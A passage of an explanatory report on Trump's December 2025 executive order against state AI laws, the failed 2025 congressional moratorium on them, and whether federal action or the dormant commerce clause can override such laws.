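# Trump's December 2025 Executive Order Against State AI Laws and Its Effect on State Legislation

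## What the order says and what it was aimed at

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directs federal agencies to curb state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The order leaves every state statute in force. Trump told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it finds most objectionable and deny some broadband money to the states that have them. He also told two regulators to look for federal rules that might displace state ones, and his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

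An executive order is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Richards, 2021), explains that an order has legal force only when it rests on a power that the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president. Federal law can also displace state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which is called preemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption*, a federal statute or regulation can displace state law expressly, or Congress's intent to displace it can be implicit in a law's structure and purpose.

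A president acting alone generally cannot preempt state law. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, countered some early headlines by writing in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Law firms told their clients much the same. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) described the order as not self-executing, and Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* advised clients to plan on continuing to comply with state AI laws.

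### The state laws of late 2025

At the signing, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, said there were more than 1,000 state AI bills and that over 100 had already passed, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. Independent trackers support the first figure. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025). MultiState, a legislative tracking firm, counted 1,136 in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), up from 635 the year before.

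Most of those bills died, however, and most of those that passed put no requirements on businesses that build or use AI. By 21 November 2025 states had enacted 136 of the bills on MultiState's list, which also includes study commissions, self-driving cars and budget items. Only 26 of the 136 put requirements on private businesses that build or use AI systems. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, counted only bills that could affect industry and found 210 of them in 42 states, of which about 9 percent became law. The "patchwork" that a company faced in late 2025 was therefore a few dozen mostly narrow laws, though states were enacting more AI laws of all kinds than in 2024, when they enacted 99.

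Four kinds of law matter for what followed. Frontier AI laws apply to developers of the largest models and address catastrophic risks, such as a security failure that injures many people or damages critical infrastructure. By late November, California had enacted SB 53, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which awaited the governor's decision.

Laws on automated decisions govern AI that helps determine who gets a job interview, a loan or medical care. The broadest was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, which had not yet taken effect. No state copied it in 2025, and legislators mostly regulated single uses of AI instead. Nebraska, for example, barred health insurers' reviewers from denying care based solely on an algorithm.

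Gluck and colleagues counted five chatbot laws that states enacted in 2025, and none in 2024. Most require a notice that the user is talking to a machine, and several add safeguards against suicide and self-harm. California's SB 243 requires operators of "companion" chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Illinois barred licensed therapists from letting AI talk to clients in their place.

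Deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, were by far the most common subject, with 65 of the 136 laws. Nearly all of these laws apply to the person who makes or spreads the fake. A few apply to companies, such as a Texas law that requires apps and websites to take down a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

Both parties sponsored state AI laws. All 50 states considered AI bills in 2025 and 38 adopted or enacted some, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Democrats introduced more than three quarters of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked, but Republicans introduced nearly 41 percent of those that governors signed. According to Cooper's *Why President Trump signed an executive order to block state AI regulations* (Associated Press, 2025), only Colorado, California, Utah and Texas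 had rules for AI across the private sector. Republicans govern Utah and Texas, so an order against state AI laws was bound to affect Trump's own allies.

### What each section of the order does

In section 1 of the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), Trump gives three reasons for acting, including the burden of complying with "50 different regulatory regimes", which he calls especially hard on start-ups. Another reason is that states increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. His only example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unequal treatment of, or impact on, protected groups through the use of AI. He writes that the law may force models to give false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact". Those words come from Colorado's definition, but Bullock's quotation of the statute shows that the word "unlawful"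 precedes them. The law covers only treatment that is already illegal, which makes it harder to argue that it forces models to give false results.

Trump also complains that some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders, which is a legal argument as well as a political one. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long read that grant as a limit on the states too. Under this doctrine, called the dormant commerce clause, judges may strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or, in some cases, burden it too heavily. Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Restraint on State Powers* traces its history. In September 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged using the doctrine against state AI laws. When the newsletter Transformer published the leaked draft of the order in *Here's the draft Trump executive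 order on AI*, it pointed out the draft's resemblance to the firm's argument.

Section 2, a single sentence, commits the United States to "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". That policy is the test for much of the rest of the order, which directs federal officials to act against state laws that conflict with it.

Section 3 requires the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court. The order lists three grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment". The task force must consult Sacks and other White House advisers about which laws to challenge.

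Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones and laws that could be referred to the task force. The order does not define "onerous", but the list must at least include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary and the White House advisers decide what else to include.

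Section 5 ties federal funding to states' AI laws. The Commerce Department runs the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for internet access, through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The department must issue a notice that makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for non-deployment funds, the BEAD money left over once network construction is paid for. Bullock put these funds at more than $21 billion. Every federal agency must also review its discretionary grants and determine whether it may reserve them for states that either have no conflicting AI law or sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant runs.

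Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a possible national standard for what companies must report and disclose about AI models, which would override state laws that conflict with it. The FCC may decide against a standard. Section 7 requires the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices applies to AI. The statement must describe circumstances in which that ban preempts state laws requiring changes to a model's truthful outputs, so the order leaves the FTC less discretion over preemption than the FCC.

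Section 8 directs Sacks and the president's science adviser to recommend legislation creating a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation has no effect unless Congress enacts it. Section 9 contains standard closing terms, including a requirement that agencies carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". The order therefore gives agencies no new power to withhold grants or override states.

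### The timetable

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Dependence on the Commerce list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 (30 days) | None; the task force may take targets from the list |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish the list of onerous laws | 11 March 2026 (90 days) | This is the list |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department, through NTIA | Issue the BEAD notice | 11 March 2026 (90 days) | Full: only states with listed laws lose money |
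| 5(b) | All agencies with discretionary grants | Review whether they can attach conditions | None | Partial: laws that conflict with the policy count even if unlisted |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the list appears | Full: publication starts the clock |
| 7 | FTC chairman | Issue the policy statement | 11 March 2026 (90 days) | None |
| 8 | Sacks and the science adviser | Write the legislative recommendation | None | None |

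If the Secretary of Commerce had published the list on the last permitted day, the FCC's deadline would have been 9 June 2026. Without a list, the FCC has no deadline and the broadband penalty cannot apply to any state, even if NTIA issues its notice on time. The lawsuits and the FTC statement can go ahead without the list.

The dates also fell in the months when most state legislatures meet. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, argued in the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess* that the short deadlines were well suited to discouraging state bills before the 2026 sessions ended, even if courts later struck the order down. He noted that states must pass budgets in those sessions, and a threat to money they have already counted on could leave a gap in the budget.

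### What the exemptions cover

Early accounts of the order often mentioned its protection for child-safety laws, but that protection is narrow. Under Section 8(b), the legislative recommendation may not propose to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The list ends with "other topics as shall be determined".

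These limits apply only to the recommendation. Sections 3 and 5 contain no such exemption, so the task force may sue over a chatbot law written to protect children, and an agency may count that law against a state when it awards grants. Sacks promised otherwise at the signing. "We're not pushing back on that," he said of children's safety, in remarks quoted by Hendrix. Mock, citing his own conversations with governors' offices, accused Sacks of misleading Republican governors about how far the exemption reached.

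Some conservative commentators expected agencies to choose to leave child-safety laws alone, which is more plausible because protecting children is popular in both parties. Bullock doubted that such a policy could last. "Child safety" has no settled definition, and states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as measures to protect children. In December 2025, a state relying on the exemption had only Sacks's word and the administration's political interest to depend on, because nothing in the order's text required the administration to honor it.

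### The leaked draft

The exemptions were a late addition. On 19 November 2025 the administration circulated a six-page draft under a blunter title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) described the text as still in flux and judged that it would have far less force than legislation. The White House then appeared to pause, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), while Congress again failed to pass a multi-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 8 December Trump announced on social media that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025).

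The operative sections barely changed between the draft and the final order. *Rumored Trump EO*, a transcription of the draft on the forum LessWrong, has the same task force, list, funding conditions and agency proceedings, with the same deadlines. The final order narrows the task force's targets from "State AI laws" in general to those inconsistent with the policy in section 2. It lets the Secretary of Commerce also name state laws that promote innovation. It also requires agencies to consult Sacks when they review their grants, which Bullock thought might make them slightly more willing to withhold money.

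Trump's advisers also cut two attacks from the opening. The draft had criticized California's SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, and had blamed such laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", alleging that their backers wanted rules to suit themselves. The advisers removed the mention of a thousand bills as well and added a line about protecting children, but kept the mention of Colorado's law. Bullock took the removal of the SB 53 criticism as a modest sign of restraint toward laws like it, and changed his estimate of the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

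On the day of the signing, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that brought back the reference to a thousand bills and the draft's warning against letting the most restrictive states dictate national policy. It also named California alongside Colorado, this time as states considering whether to make AI companies "insert left-wing ideology in their programming".

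## The failed attempts in Congress to block state AI laws in 2025

Congress can preempt state law by statute, and Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to use that power against state AI laws before Trump signed the order. They first attached a moratorium to the year's main budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In the autumn they tried to add it to the annual defense bill, but Congress finished the bill without it.

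### The House moratorium

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the tax and spending package that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) noted at the time that the moratorium might break the Senate's rules for such bills. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

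The moratorium was in a section that would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems. States would have received none of this money, and the ban would have applied to all of them. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an archived copy of the section, shows that it would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. It defined automated decision systems to include any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition covers much software that few people would call AI, such as an insurer's pricing formula.

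There were two exceptions. One protected any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. The other protected laws that removed obstacles to AI or sped up its adoption, but only if any fees they charged were cost-based and they put no substantive requirement on AI beyond those in federal law or in general laws that treated comparable technology the same way. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so read literally, the second exception did not protect an ordinary consumer protection law, whose main purpose is not to promote AI.

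The moratorium would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and an opponent of the moratorium, listed laws that states could not have enforced. Besides Colorado's AI Act, they included Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI, and Maryland's rules for state agencies that buy AI. The list also included provisions of privacy laws in 17 states, among them Texas, Tennessee and Indiana, that let consumers opt out of automated profiling. Victims of sexual deepfakes would have lost the right to sue under some state laws, although criminal charges would still have been possible. The list marked some entries as uncertain, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against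 AI copies of their voices.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The obstacle in the Senate was the Byrd Rule. It keeps provisions that are mainly about non-budgetary policy out of reconciliation bills, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling. A ban on enforcing state laws does not by itself spend or raise money, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal spending.

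TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprinted the text that Cruz released on 5 June. The text added $500 million to BEAD and allowed states to spend program money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. NTIA could not commit BEAD money to a state that was enforcing AI laws, and states had to certify that they were complying. NTIA could also take back ("deobligate") a state's grant if the state broke the moratorium. The ban still ran for ten years, but the text dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties.

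This draft did not fully solve the Byrd Rule problem. Its ban on enforcement applied to every "eligible entity", whether or not it took new money, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the provision was still a standalone ban like the House's. The Senate parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared the measure on the weekend of 21 June, but reopened her review within days and asked for a rewrite. Cruz's committee published new text on 25 June, with the moratorium now called a "temporary pause". Two days later, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian had decided the pause could stay in the bill if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

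### How much money was at risk

Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about whether the text met that test. Cruz's committee described the pause as voluntary. According to a press release quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, a state had to accept the pause "if-and only if" it chose to take part of the $500 million.

Cantwell answered in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. NTIA had already committed that money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies building the networks. She read the bill as blocking a state's commitments to those companies until it certified that it would not enforce its AI laws. NTIA could also take back an old grant and reissue it with the new conditions. She gave the example of Utah, which had its own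 AI laws and had not yet passed its $317 million allocation on to builders.

After examining the wording, LawAI lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) agreed with much of this in *The AI Moratorium*. They thought the freeze on new commitments covered only money committed after the bill became law, a narrower reading than Cantwell's. But they found that the power to take grants back "clearly and unambiguously" reached all $42.45 billion. Some conservatives shared that concern, and The Daily Signal cited the LawAI analysis when it criticized the measure.

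The drafters then limited the power to states that had accepted some of the new money. Bullock (2025) concluded in a follow-up, *The AI moratorium*, that a state could now clearly opt out by refusing its share. A state that accepted any of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law could still lose all its BEAD funding. On this reading, the pause was optional, as Cruz said, but a state that opted in faced the risk Cantwell described, with far more than $500 million at stake. If NTIA had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have received less than $4 million and put $317 million at risk.

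On 30 June Cantwell's office argued that states could not safely refuse the money, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could reject a state's broadband plan unless it included the new funds, Broadband Breakfast reported. Bullock expected the choice to divide states by wealth, since California and New York could afford to turn the money down and keep regulating AI, while poorer and more rural states might take it and stop.

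Private lawsuits raised a separate problem. The text barred participating states from enforcing AI laws and did not limit the remedy to the loss of grants. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) concluded that an AI company could probably use the pause in court to defeat a state's case against it. The paper argued that this broke the Byrd Rule, because a company's right to sue is not a "necessary term or condition" of a grant between two governments. The parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on the point.

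### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise and the 99–1 vote

Axios calculated that removing the pause would take four Republican votes if every Democrat voted to remove it. The Texas Tribune (2025) identified Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as four leading Republican critics in the Senate. Cruz could lose few votes, and on 29 June he reached a deal with Blackburn.

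Their text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years. It also exempted generally applicable laws, even those not meant to promote AI, and named several, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The exemption for name, image, voice and likeness laws was meant to preserve the ELVIS Act. But a law qualified only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

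Critics focused on that phrase. A coalition of more than 130 organizations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, said states had written many of these laws specifically for algorithms. Such laws "burden AI systems by design", so the exemption might not cover the laws it named. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought even the ELVIS Act could fail the test. The text did not define the phrase, so courts would have had to interpret it case by case. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that the resulting lawsuits could produce a new patchwork.

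Blackburn withdrew her support for the compromise within a day, saying in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). On the night of 30 June, she joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole section. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that he blamed outside interests, including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the many Republican state officials who had also opposed him.

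The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on 1 July to remove the pause on state AI laws from the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the bill as a whole, voted to keep the pause. Trump signed the bill without the pause on 4 July.

The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed preemption. Once Blackburn withdrew and the deal collapsed, Republicans who favored preemption had little reason to cast a losing vote for it. Cruz himself voted to strike the section and urged his colleagues to do the same. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and had campaigned against the pause, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. A final bill with the AI language might also have had trouble in the House, which had passed its version by one vote. Andrews reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among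 the members who said they would not support such a bill.

### The arguments on each side

Supporters wanted one national rule. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company would comply with 50 sets of regulations. Others argued that conflicting state rules would help China catch up. Businesses outside AI development shared the concern about differing state laws. The National Association of Manufacturers warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" in a letter excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. TechNet, a technology trade group, said a pause would help Congress write a federal framework.

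The weakness in this case was that both the House bill and Cruz's would have stopped states from enforcing their laws without setting a federal standard for AI companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn made this her main argument on the Senate floor. She said Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy, children's safety or digital copies of artists, and "it is our states" that had acted. She did not object to preemption itself. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her office, she said states should keep their powers until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation."

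State officials of both parties made the same case. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a press secretary in Trump's first term, led a letter of protest from a majority of Republican governors. Inside Privacy also counted 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Cruz's plan would probably have jeopardized his own state's share of the money, because Texas Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law.

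Parents and child-safety groups objected that companies would face no rules at all. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to senators that the moratorium gave AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Blackburn also worried about children's safety online, which is partly why her compromise with Cruz exempted laws on the subject.

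### The defense bill

The White House continued to pursue the idea over the summer. According to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), the administration's July AI Action Plan proposed withholding broadband money from states whose AI laws federal officials judged too burdensome, but the administration had not acted on the proposal by November.

On 17 November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were seeking support for adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump endorsed the plan on social media the next evening, calling for "one Federal Standard" and telling Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill".

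The plan had the same weaknesses as in June. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that Scalise had published no text and that neither the Senate majority leader nor the Speaker had campaigned for the plan. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it "a poison pill". Unlike a reconciliation bill, a defense bill also needs Democratic votes in the Senate. In early December, congressional leaders left preemption out of the defense bill.

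The administration had prepared for that outcome with a draft order, which was circulating one day after Trump's post. Trump signed the final version soon after the attempt to use the defense bill failed. The timing suggests that the draft served first to pressure Congress and then as a substitute for a statute.

### What the order borrowed

The order's main financial threat, the loss of BEAD money, came from Cruz's bill. His version put existing grants at risk only if a state accepted new money, whereas the order threatens leftover BEAD funds in any state with a listed law, as Bullock pointed out. Under the order's other funding condition, a state can keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce its AI law while the grant runs, which is similar to the pause Cruz asked states to certify.

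The order's child-safety exemption has a precedent in the Blackburn-Cruz compromise, but it applies only to the order's proposal to Congress. Both texts also use the idea of "burden". The compromise made it a test for judges to apply to a state law, while the order has the Commerce Secretary decide which laws are "onerous". The order targets selected laws, whereas the House and Cruz had tried to suspend nearly all state AI laws.

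## Whether a president can override state AI laws

Trump could not suspend state AI laws by executive order, though Congress could have done so by statute in 2025. Under the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, the Constitution, statutes that Congress passes under it, and treaties override state law. Federal regulations can also override state law, but only when an agency issues them under a power that Congress has granted. An order that tells officials what to do does not fall into any of these categories. The Attorney General's judgment that a state law is unlawful does not invalidate it either, as Ropes & Gray pointed out.

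To defeat a state AI law, the administration has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with existing federal law. The order suggests two main grounds: the Constitution's commerce clause and "existing Federal regulations".

### Presidents acting without Congress

The leading case on presidents who act without Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills because a labor dispute threatened production. The Supreme Court ruled that his war powers did not let him take control of a domestic industry. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has rejected it. Congress had declined to let presidents seize mills and had set up another way to handle major strikes, so Truman could rely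 only on powers that the Constitution itself gave him.

In *Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a series of posts on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, Bernard Bell applied Jackson's reasoning to the leaked draft of Trump's order. He argued that Trump had turned the moratorium the Senate rejected into an executive order. He also thought Trump's national security argument was weaker than Truman's, because a technological race has less to do with the president's role as commander in chief than a war does.

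The comparison has limits. Bell conceded that a vote in one chamber carries less weight than a statute like the one Truman faced. The 99–1 margin also overstated senators' opposition to preemption. Truman seized steel mills, while Trump told the Justice Department to sue, and judges will decide the suits. *Youngstown* would clearly bar a president from declaring state AI laws void, but it is a weaker objection to challenging them in court.

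Bell also cited an order by President Bill Clinton that barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced strikers. Clinton issued it after a filibuster blocked a bill to ban the practice. A federal appeals court struck the order down in 1996 because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, but no comparable federal statute protects state AI laws.

### The argument from interstate commerce

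The order's main legal theory is that some state AI laws violate the dormant commerce clause. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, set out the theory at length for Andreessen Horowitz. They wrote that, in addition to the limits on discrimination and excessive burdens, a state may not regulate conduct wholly outside its borders. Few AI laws openly favor local companies, so Perault and Ramaswamy relied mostly on the limits on excessive burdens and regulating out-of-state conduct.

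AI developers usually train one model and offer it everywhere. According to an article in Lawfare, they do not carry out separate training runs for each state, so a state that changes how they train a model may change the product for the whole country.

A state law can also apply to developers who never chose to do business in that state. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 covered any model "deployed" in the state. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that a developer in Washington State could face liability in New York because another company had used the developer's model to build a service there. Open-source developers would be especially exposed because anyone can download their models, and even a license that banned use in New York would be easy to ignore.

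Perault and Ramaswamy added that companies often cannot pass on the cost of compliance, because many AI products are free. They also argued that safety protocols, audits and disclosures are procedures with no clear link to safer products, and that they could draw a small company's staff away from more routine safety problems.

Some precedents help them. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on train length that forced railroads to break up their trains at the Arizona border or run shorter ones in other states as well. In 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota drug-price law because it controlled prices in sales outside the state.

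### Cantaloupes and pork

The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Arizona had required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes within the state, even if they could do it more cheaply elsewhere. The state's only aim was to protect its growers' reputation. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement. It held that a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce stands unless the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The word "putative" means that judges start from the benefits the state claims.

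The justices also remarked that Arizona's rule was not a safety law, and courts had long accepted local safety regulation. Bullock thought this made *Pike* a poor precedent for attacking laws such as the RAISE Act, which New York's legislators passed by a large majority as a safety measure. Perault and Ramaswamy may be right that the act would do little for safety, but Bullock called that a policy judgment and doubted that a federal court would overrule the legislature on it.

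The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges even harder. California had banned the sale of pork, including pork from other states, if the pig's mother had been kept in a stall too small to turn around in. California accounts for about 13 percent of the country's pork market, and producers expected their costs to rise by 9.2 percent. They did not claim that the law favored Californian farmers. All nine justices agreed that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects business in other states. Five voted against the producers, but for different reasons.

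| Justices | Can judges weigh economic costs against benefits such as animal welfare? | Did the producers describe a substantial burden? | Outcome they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | End the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | End the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes, with caution | No | End the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes, when they cannot avoid it | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

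A challenger needs a majority to answer yes to both questions, and only four justices did. Those four would only have let the case against California's law continue, although Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that they would have invalidated it. Still, six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test. With the other votes unchanged from 2023, an AI company could get past this stage if either Sotomayor or Kagan decided that the burden on AI was more substantial than the burden on pork.

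Supporters of preemption say AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than older products. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* makes this argument under the heading "AI Is Not Pencils or Pork Bellies". Perault and Ramaswamy stressed that pork producers could set some pigs aside for California or stop selling there. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Ross* that separating pigs by destination was all but impossible and that many producers could not afford to leave the California market, and California's law survived anyway. Open-source AI is a better example for supporters, because its developers may have no way to leave a state's market.

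Technology may also weaken the Commerce Clause case against state AI laws. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, an early internet case, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that this reasoning is out of date. Online services can now locate users and change features state by state, and the Supreme Court considered how the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas age-verification law in 2025. That case concerned free speech, so it bears only indirectly on commerce. But *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, a Texas Law Review essay, argues that *Ross* itself supports judging state internet laws partly by whether services can locate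 their users.

This reply works well for rules about what a chatbot shows its users, such as a notice that they are talking to a machine. It works less well for rules about training, which a company cannot easily vary by state, and hardly at all for open models that people run on their own computers.

Bullock concluded that the task force might defeat at least one state AI law on these grounds, but that Colorado's law and the best-known frontier AI laws would probably survive. Some conservatives had similar doubts. Jipping and Malcolm (2025), lawyers at the conservative Heritage Foundation, supported a national AI policy in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*. But they noted that state AI laws treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike, so the doctrine's core rule does not apply to those laws.

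Andreessen Horowitz's later piece *The Evidence Gap* acknowledges that the law on out-of-state conduct is unsettled and that the *Pike* test is the hardest part of the analysis. The libertarian Cato Institute (July 2026) proposed a different theory, which it called the obstruction doctrine. Before comparing any costs and benefits, judges would consider whether a state law undermines what the Constitution requires for a working union. Cato traced the idea to *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), which it said scholars had largely overlooked. Cato offered the theory partly because *Ross* had narrowed the existing doctrine, and a judge who accepted the theory would be extending the law.

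### Two example laws

Suppose a state requires every large AI developer that sells there to publish a safety plan. The law treats local and outside companies alike, so a challenger would have to rely on *Pike*. The burden is the cost of writing and publishing the plan, which is modest for a large company. Bullock noted that every frontier developer already publishes such plans. The claimed benefit is public safety.

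A challenger could object that no company can write a plan for one state alone, since it sells the same model everywhere. That is not enough under *Ross*, where pork producers also faced pressure to change their practices nationwide. Publishing a document in one state also does not change the product people use in another. The law would very probably stand, although a company could still argue that it violates the First Amendment by compelling speech.

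The challenge would be stronger if the state told developers how to train their models, or if two states imposed requirements that no single model could meet. Different rules about what the plans must contain would not create such a conflict, because a company could publish a longer plan that satisfied both states.

If the same law exempted companies with headquarters in the state, it would openly discriminate against out-of-state companies, and a judge would not need to apply the *Pike* balancing test. The state would have to show that it had no fairer way to achieve a legitimate aim, and states almost never succeed. Safety could not justify the exemption, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a local company makes it. *Ross* would not help the state either, because the pork producers in that case had not alleged discrimination. Bullock gave a similar example of a law that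 would probably be unconstitutional.

An exemption for small companies would be different, even if most of the companies it spared were local. A state can also regulate large AI developers without discriminating, even if all of them are based elsewhere. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's limits on oil producers even though the state had no producers of its own. There is even less reason to suspect California's laws of protectionism, because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters there.

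### Whether existing federal rules already displace state laws

Federal rules can displace a state law that stops a company from doing what those rules allow. The International Center for Law & Economics, a pro-market research group, gives the example of a slaughterhouse with a pig that cannot walk. If federal law lets the slaughterhouse handle the pig one way and state law requires another, federal law prevails.

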